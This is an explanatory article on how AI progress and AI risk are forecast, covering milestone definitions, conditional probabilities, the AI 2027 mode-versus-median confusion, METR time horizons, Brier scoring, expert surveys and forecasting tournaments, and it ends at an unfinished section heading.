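# Forecasting AI progress and AI risk under uncertainty

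## What is being forecast and why it is uncertain

AI forecasters estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability and how likely it is to cause large-scale harm. Their estimates are usually dates or probabilities, such as a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a given year, or a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary widely, so two people who give different dates for AGI may just be defining it differently.

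A forecast of progress is about when AI will pass a milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming, while a forecast of risk is about whether a disaster will follow. Someone who expects AGI in three years may think it fairly safe, and someone who expects it in forty may fear a disaster.

Forecasts of AI progress come due within months or years, so anyone can check them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. No one can check extinction forecasts this way, because nobody would be left to do so if extinction happened, and until then a forecast of 5% by 2100 stays open for another 74 years.

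### Event, deadline and condition

A probability of this sort is clear only if it comes with an event, a deadline and a condition. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes dated predictions about AI, gave all three in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The event is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI.

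The forecast depends on which event is being forecast. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, a more demanding milestone, the same forecasters gave 35% to 65% by the same deadline. A smaller change in wording can shift the forecast far more. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about automating every occupation, the dates were decades later. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed these figures in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and could not see why the gap should be so large, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

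The probability of a disaster depends on the deadline. If the chance is 2% in every year in which the disaster has not yet happened (the hazard rate), the total chance is about 18% over ten years, 64% over fifty years, and 87% over a century. People in the field often give their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or something comparable, and they often leave out the deadline. One person could say 18% and another 64% even if they agree completely about the yearly danger, because they have different periods in mind.

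The conditions attached to a forecast are the easiest part to leave out. Imagine a forecaster who gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if development runs freely, and 10% if governments or companies slow it down. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Both 60% and 45% accurately state her view, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell whether it allows for a slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, that their group of professional forecasters had been unclear about this. The group's supporting documents implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what happens if AI moves as fast as is technically feasible.

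### The most likely year and the median

Forecasters who take their uncertainty seriously divide 100% of the probability among all the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does, rather than picking one year. The figures below are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
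| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031–2040 | 28% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | – |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year (the mode) for the milestone, but gives it only an 18% chance of happening that year. The median, the point by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened, is in 2030. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very far in the future.

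The best-known confusion over this distinction concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI speeds up AI research until AI far surpasses people. The scenario puts the decisive events in 2027, and many readers took that year for a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In April 2025, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

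Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post that presented the scenario, reported at launch that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. This is evidence against reading the note as a retreat made once progress had turned out slower than the story. The post gave two reasons for keeping 2027: it was still his most likely year, and changing it would have been annoying. On a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland similarly recalled that basically all the team members saw 2027 as one of the likeliest years or close to it. The group accepts, however, that it did not report its old medians very prominently.

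This confusion led several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, to overstate the delay in the group's forecast when it published a new model at the end of 2025. They compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a median-type figure from the new model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of roughly two and a half years. Counting from 2027 adds a year that comes only from switching statistics.

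### One person's doubt, disagreement, and Knightian uncertainty

A forecaster can also fix the date and assign probabilities to what AI will be able to do by then. Many people measure this with the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and does not mean that the AI works for two hours or can do any two-hour job.

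In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours by March, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

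The measurement was less certain than the forecast, however. The 95% confidence interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By May, METR was warning that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours with the tasks it had. So it can be hard to tell whether a progress forecast was right even after its date has passed. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

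Disagreement between forecasters is distinct from the uncertainty of any one forecaster. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked in the same group, with the same evidence and largely the same models, yet their medians in April 2025 were three years apart. Neither man's own range of years would have shown that gap. A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. A median of 2047 could come from a thousand researchers who all vaguely expect AGI around mid-century, or from two camps, one expecting it in a few years and the other in a hundred. In the 2023 survey, some answers were indeed within a few years and others centuries away.

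Agreement among forecasters can be weaker evidence than it looks. All the AI Futures forecasters came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 after reading the same METR report, which they name as the biggest single influence on them, so their forecasts are not independent confirmations of that date.

The whole method might also be wrong. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that codes better than the best humans. Lifland's own median was 2030, after he added time in case the model rested on confused thinking or left out something important. That seems sensible, but he could not have worked out from past cases whether to add two years or ten.

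In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. An insurer faces risk because it does not know which houses will burn down next year but has long records of how many do. Uncertainty, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty, applies when there is no sound basis for a probability. AI forecasts involve both. A forecast of the time horizon six months ahead can use several years of measurements, but there are no comparable cases for estimating the chance that AI more capable than people would kill them all. Kokotajlo and colleagues called their project "an impossible task" and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war, but they published it because they thought others could later judge whether a concrete guess was right. People also disagree about whether to act on such forecasts.

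### How to score a forecast

The practice of scoring experts' predictions owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War contradicted one another on basic points (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected political and economic predictions, checked them against outcomes, and reported in a 2005 book that the specialists had done barely better than chance. From 2011 he and his colleagues entered teams of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. A small share of the volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did far better than the rest year after year. Their record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolved within about a year, so it may not carry over to questions about AGI in 2050.

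Forecasts are scored partly on calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

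The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards people for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. (Brier's original version gives numbers twice as large, and some publications still use it.) Take two forecasters, one who gives an event 90% and one who gives it 60%:

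| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 |
| 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |

If the event happens, the bold forecaster wins by 0.15. If it does not, she loses by 0.45, three times as much. Over many such questions, she beats her rival only if more than 75% of the events happen. If eight out of ten happen, she averages 0.17 and her rival averages 0.20. If seven out of ten happen, she averages 0.25, the same score she would get by answering 50% every time, and her rival averages 0.22. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. The accuracy that Harford reports for typical superforecasters on one current benchmark corresponds to a score of about 0.10.

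We can therefore learn little about a forecaster's skill from a single question, and forecasts of extinction offer only one. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100, another gives 1%, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores, where 0 is perfect, are 0.01 and 0.0001. A government would act very differently depending on which forecast it believed, but both scores look excellent, and the gap between them is far too small to show which person understood the danger better.

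### Where the numbers come from

The most visible source of forecasts is public statements by the heads of AI companies, who see the next generation of systems before anyone else but also have products to sell and money to raise. 80,000 Hours interpreted their statements in January 2025 as implying a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, though the executives usually did not define AGI precisely.

Trend models extend a measured curve, such as computing power or the time horizon, until it reaches a level that the modeller equates with the milestone. The choice of that level is often less reliable than the extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues had used the time horizon to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers, but by August 2026 they thought it unclear what horizon would correspond to that, or whether any finite one would. The curve may also measure tasks that differ from the work the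 milestone involves. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update showed continued fast gains on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

Some forecasting panels recruit people with good records on other subjects, while others pool the guesses of anyone who wants to take part. In 2022, a panel of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, used the same definition of AGI and gave a 25% chance by around 2029. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, which explains some of the gap.

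Surveys collect forecasts from the most people. The researchers who answer them know the technology, and 80,000 Hours considers them less self-selected than company heads or AI enthusiasts, but few have practiced forecasting. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

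## How surveys of AI researchers arrive at their estimates

Many of the survey figures in debates about AI come from a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues keep the questions almost unchanged so that they can compare answers across years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers.

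In that survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, a milestone the team called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The 50% date for the automation of every occupation, or "full automation of labour" (FAOL), was 2116. Both dates depend heavily on how the team worded its questions and combined the answers.

### Who answers, and what they see

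In 2023 the team tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and one journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, 15% of whom took part. For the previous survey, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they had contacted authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people had responded. The 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, which suggests that widening the pool did not by itself change the results much.

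A survey about the future of AI may attract mainly people who worry about it. The 2023 invitation therefore described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also paid respondents $50 each, after a trial in which offering payment substantially raised the response rate.

Each respondent sees only some of the questions. The team asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, but gave each person only four of them at random, which produced about 250 estimates per task. Random assignment also lets the team test its wording. Two large random groups of researchers should hold roughly the same views, so if they give very different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is probably responsible.

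### From three answers to one date

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed years. For HLMI, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The team then fits a curve to each person's three points to estimate what their answers would have been for all other years. They use the gamma distribution, in which the probability of arrival around *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*). Here *k* sets the curve's shape and *θ* sets how far it stretches over time. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually passes near the three answers rather than exactly through them.

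A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that a milestone will never arrive. When respondents wrote "never", the team entered 100 million years. Another 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event with a 30% chance of happening within ten years has at least a 30% chance of happening within twenty. The team deleted those answers.

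Finally, the team averages the curves by calculating, for each year, the mean of the respondents' probabilities that the milestone will be feasible by then. For HLMI, this average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because 2047 comes from the average curve, it may differ from the year that the researcher in the middle of the group would give for a 50% chance.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data and pointed out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. To see how much can depend on the choice of curve, suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. The table compares a gamma curve with a lognormal curve, which is also a common choice and has a longer tail.

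| | Her answer | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Chance within 40 years | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Time until a 50% chance | – | 64 years | 73 years |
| Time until a 90% chance | – | about 210 years | about 530 years |

Both curves fit her answers to within about a percentage point. But she never said when the chance would reach 50% or 90%, so those dates depend on which curve the analyst picked. The two 90% dates are more than three centuries apart.

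How a survey combines people's forecasts can matter just as much. In an invented example, five researchers each assume a constant hazard rate, which gives a simple case of the gamma curve.

| Researcher | Own 50% date | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 51 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 years | 65% | 83% |
| B | 25 years | 56% | 76% |
| C | 30 years | 50% | 69% |
| D | 300 years | 7% | 11% |
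| E | 300 years | 7% | 11% |
| Average chance | – | 37% | 50% |

The median of the respondents' own 50% dates is 30 years away. The average of their probability curves takes 51 years to reach 50%, because the two sceptics' low probabilities reduce it. Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities would give 135 years.

The median date reflects the view of a typical researcher in the group. The average curve is more useful to an outsider who doesn't know which of the five to trust and so weights them equally. Both are valid, but readers need to know which one a headline is based on. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Adamczewski's code is open source, so anyone who prefers other choices can try them on the real data.

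### Why the two milestones are 69 years apart

Taken literally, the definitions imply that full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but do not know which is correct. The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. Some respondents may think of occupations as involving physical work in a way that tasks do not. Others may be estimating when employers would actually replace everyone, although both questions include an instruction to consider only feasibility.

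The order of the questions may also matter. Before dating FAOL, respondents date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. They therefore reach the FAOL question just after thinking about the hardest cases. The occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics, which is close to their own work, followed by the sciences. The question order seems a plausible cause of much of the delay, but the survey cannot confirm this because everyone who dated FAOL answered the same questions first.

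The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also changes the dates. In 2023, a random half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while the other half got fixed years and put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Fixed years had also produced later dates in earlier surveys.

Part of the explanation may be that respondents asked about fixed years never have to name a 50% date. If someone gives low probabilities for all three years, the fitted curve determines their 50% date, as it did for the invented respondent above. Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so the team weights them equally, and 2047 is a compromise between them.

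The wording therefore moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year change in opinion that attracted attention when the results came out. The 50% date for HLMI had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but the next survey put it 13 years earlier, after a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for FAOL came forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

These shifts are probably real, because the team gave both versions equal weight each time. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 group as a whole had.

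Respondents changed their minds much less about specific tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, it is odd that they moved their forecast for the automation of everything more than a decade earlier while barely changing their forecasts for the specific tasks AI would master along the way.

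Many respondents also seem unaware of how much they disagree. Only 10% said they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI.

### What the risk questions found

In 2023 the team asked about disaster in four ways. Almost all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence by dividing 100% probability among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

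| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. A newspaper could truthfully report either 5% or 19% as what AI researchers think.

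Respondents gave a higher median and mean probability to extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI than to extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, as they had in 2022. These estimates are inconsistent, because the second outcome includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should not differ so much by chance. Naming a specific cause may have raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

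The deadline, however, made little difference to the median, which was 5% both with a limit of 100 years and without one. Perhaps the researchers think nearly all the danger lies within those 100 years, which would be reasonable if they expect HLMI by 2047. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, in which case their figures are closer to a general expression of concern than to a forecast.

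Most respondents saw some chance of both good and bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The median risk estimates were the same in 2023 as in 2022, although the expected arrival of HLMI had moved 13 years earlier. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Someone who thinks that safety research needs time should become more worried when HLMI is expected sooner, so either most respondents do not think this way or their risk estimates are not closely connected to their HLMI dates.

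### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them "are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected to questions that assume someone will build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

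The general question about long-run effects does tell respondents to assume HLMI. A researcher who doubts that HLMI is possible has to describe a future he does not expect, and readers may mistake his answer for an unconditional forecast. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment do not tell respondents to assume HLMI, and their medians are just as high or higher, which suggests that the assumption alone does not produce the result. This does not fully answer Dietterich's objection, because respondents reach those three questions at the end of a survey that has already asked them at length about machines overtaking people.

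The survey also covers more ordinary harms. Respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Replying to critics of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace notes that half of the respondents got the questions about such everyday risks before any mention of extinction.

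Another objection is that people who rarely work with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Ezra Karger and his colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave odds of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and being told to answer in the form "1 in X".

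Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. She also notes that many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are even harder to explain as rounding. The researchers who had thought most about the effects of very capable AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who had thought least, so further thought does not seem to lower the estimates.

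These are good arguments against rounding as the cause, but weaker ones against the possibility that people have no settled probability in mind and base their answers on how the question is asked. Asking for a percentage suggests numbers between 1 and 100, while an example about lightning suggests one in hundreds of thousands. Grace is right that the lower answers are not necessarily more accurate, but answers that can change by a factor of a million give little support to any particular figure. She says readers should treat the results as rough estimates, useful mainly for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

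She also concedes that the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers futures in which people survive but lose all control over what happens to them. The survey cannot show how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying, and some respondents' written comments suggest that they had other disasters in mind. Headlines that report a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstate what the researchers said.

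### Who stays away

Critics worry most about the low response rate. If unconcerned researchers quit the survey when they saw questions about extinction, the remaining answers would make the field look more worried than it is. AI Impacts can largely rule this out, because 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end of the survey.

Suppose the missing 5% were the least worried people. Out of 100 who started, the middle person would be the 50th from the bottom, who is the 45th of the 95 who stayed. That person also answered 5%, so the median would not change.

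No such calculation is possible for the 85% of researchers who never took part. If all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. The evidence about these non-respondents is indirect. Only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts cannot make up much of the sample. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, and who had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on it, gave the same median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

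The team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risk figures, so a sample that included them in proportion would be slightly more worried. These comparisons make a large bias towards alarm look unlikely, though they don't prove that non-respondents think like respondents.

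Surveys that recruit and question people differently can leave very different impressions. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answered the title question with "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey.

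The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The London team asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The London question also shows what comes to mind first, whereas asking for a probability makes every respondent consider extinction.

More recent results suggest growing support for slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one.

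Some of this large apparent change of opinion over three years may be real, but it would be rash to infer a trend from two differently worded questions. The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option, and it asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic, which is not necessarily the policy they would support. The 17-year gap between answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions shows how much wording can affect results.

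Who is asked can affect the estimate even more than how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave a median chance of 25% that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment before 2100. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the next 100 years.

The safety leaders have spent much longer on the question than most AI researchers, and they answered after more than two further years of rapid progress. But people often go into AI safety because they already think the danger is great, and those who conclude that it is small tend to leave or never join. The 59 also include only participants who agreed to have their answers published. The safety leaders' extra knowledge probably does not explain the whole difference, since in AI Impacts' survey the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave only somewhat higher figures than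 the rest.

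## Forecasting panels, tournaments and AI forecasters

A one-off survey can show that safety specialists and other AI researchers disagree, but not why they disagree or which group forecasts better. Organisers of forecasting panels try to find out by questioning the same people repeatedly, asking for written reasons, recruiting comparison groups such as superforecasters and members of the public, and scoring the forecasts as outcomes become known.

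Only near-term answers can be checked soon enough to help judge the forecasters. The organisers hope to use them to decide whose views on 2050 or 2100 deserve more weight, but nobody has yet shown that people who forecast the next year well also forecast the next half-century well.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts argued about threats to humanity. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

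Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams so that each group had to answer the other's arguments. In the fourth, each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. To score well, participants had to understand the opposing view well enough to predict the forecasts of people who held it. The organisers also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

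When Ezra Karger and his colleagues published the results in 2023, they reported these medians for the period up to 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

In the two AI rows, "experts" means the AI specialists. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. The experts' 6% is for extinction from any cause. It is easy to misquote as the risk of extinction from AI, which the AI specialists put at half that.

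The AI specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The two groups disagreed on most subjects, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that their largest disagreement was about AI.

Months of argument barely changed either side's estimates. One reason may be that, by Bayes' rule, raising an estimate from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. A good argument seldom persuades people that much when they have heard many good arguments for disasters that never came. The sceptics had no decisive observation to offer either, so the specialists had little reason to lower their estimates.

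The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a more direct approach, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It recruited sceptics and people concerned about AI. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

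The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute seems to be about how soon the worst could happen and how deadly it would be, and events before 2030 would settle little of that.

Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. This is some evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but it is indirect, because someone who misjudges how fast AI will progress can still be right about how dangerous it is.

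### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three rounds. The 339 experts were computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, whom the organisers chose as the kind of people policymakers would consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

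The organisers give panelists historical data, where it exists, and the exact rules for settling each question, and they tie panelists' pay to accuracy. In the first three rounds the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Joining LEAP is a bigger commitment than answering one survey. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' lists for the four groups, 280 (7%) had completed a survey by the first report, less than half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the lists, and their main results did not change. But reweighting corrects only for traits the organisers could observe, so it would miss a difference in opinion between participants and non-participants with similar careers.

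The four kinds of expert gave much the same answers. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less still. The close agreement between experts and superforecasters is surprising given the tournament's results, but LEAP's first rounds covered AI's abilities and uses rather than extinction.

Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than a 30% chance. (These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.) On questions that let panelists express a range, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in the forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts.

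In an invented example with the same split, three experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Their central estimates are 8%, 18% and 28%, and each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's own uncertainty | 8² | 64 | 49% |
| Disagreement between the experts | (10² + 0² + 10²) / 3 | 67 | 51% |
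| Total | 64 + 67 | 131 | 100% |

The standard deviation for the whole group is the square root of 131, or about 11 points. Someone who consulted only one of these experts would see a standard deviation of 8 and be too confident. The experts may also be too confident. If one of them knew that equally qualified colleagues differed from her this much, she would have good reason to widen her range.

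### Votes reported as probabilities

One question in LEAP's first round led to a dispute about what its answers meant. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

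The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues initially reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but it was an expected share of the vote. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

A forecaster's expected vote share for "rapid" matches her probability of rapid progress only if the panel will be unanimous. Suppose that 60% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it were the best match, and that 20% would choose it if it were not, because people read the descriptions differently. A forecaster who sees a 7.5% chance of rapid progress should then expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes (0.075 × 60% + 0.925 × 20%). Someone who expects a unanimous panel and sees a 23% chance of rapid progress would give the same answer.

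After the blogger titotal and others pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, so no option fitted panelists who expected AI to stall. A co-author of the report replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree that much about the present, they may also disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, which makes it even harder to treat the vote shares as probabilities.

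The organisers sensibly asked about votes, because they wanted to pay for accuracy and a future vote gives them a result to score. When they asked about AGI in 2026, they asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which avoided the ambiguity and still gave them a result to score.

### What the panel forecast in 2026

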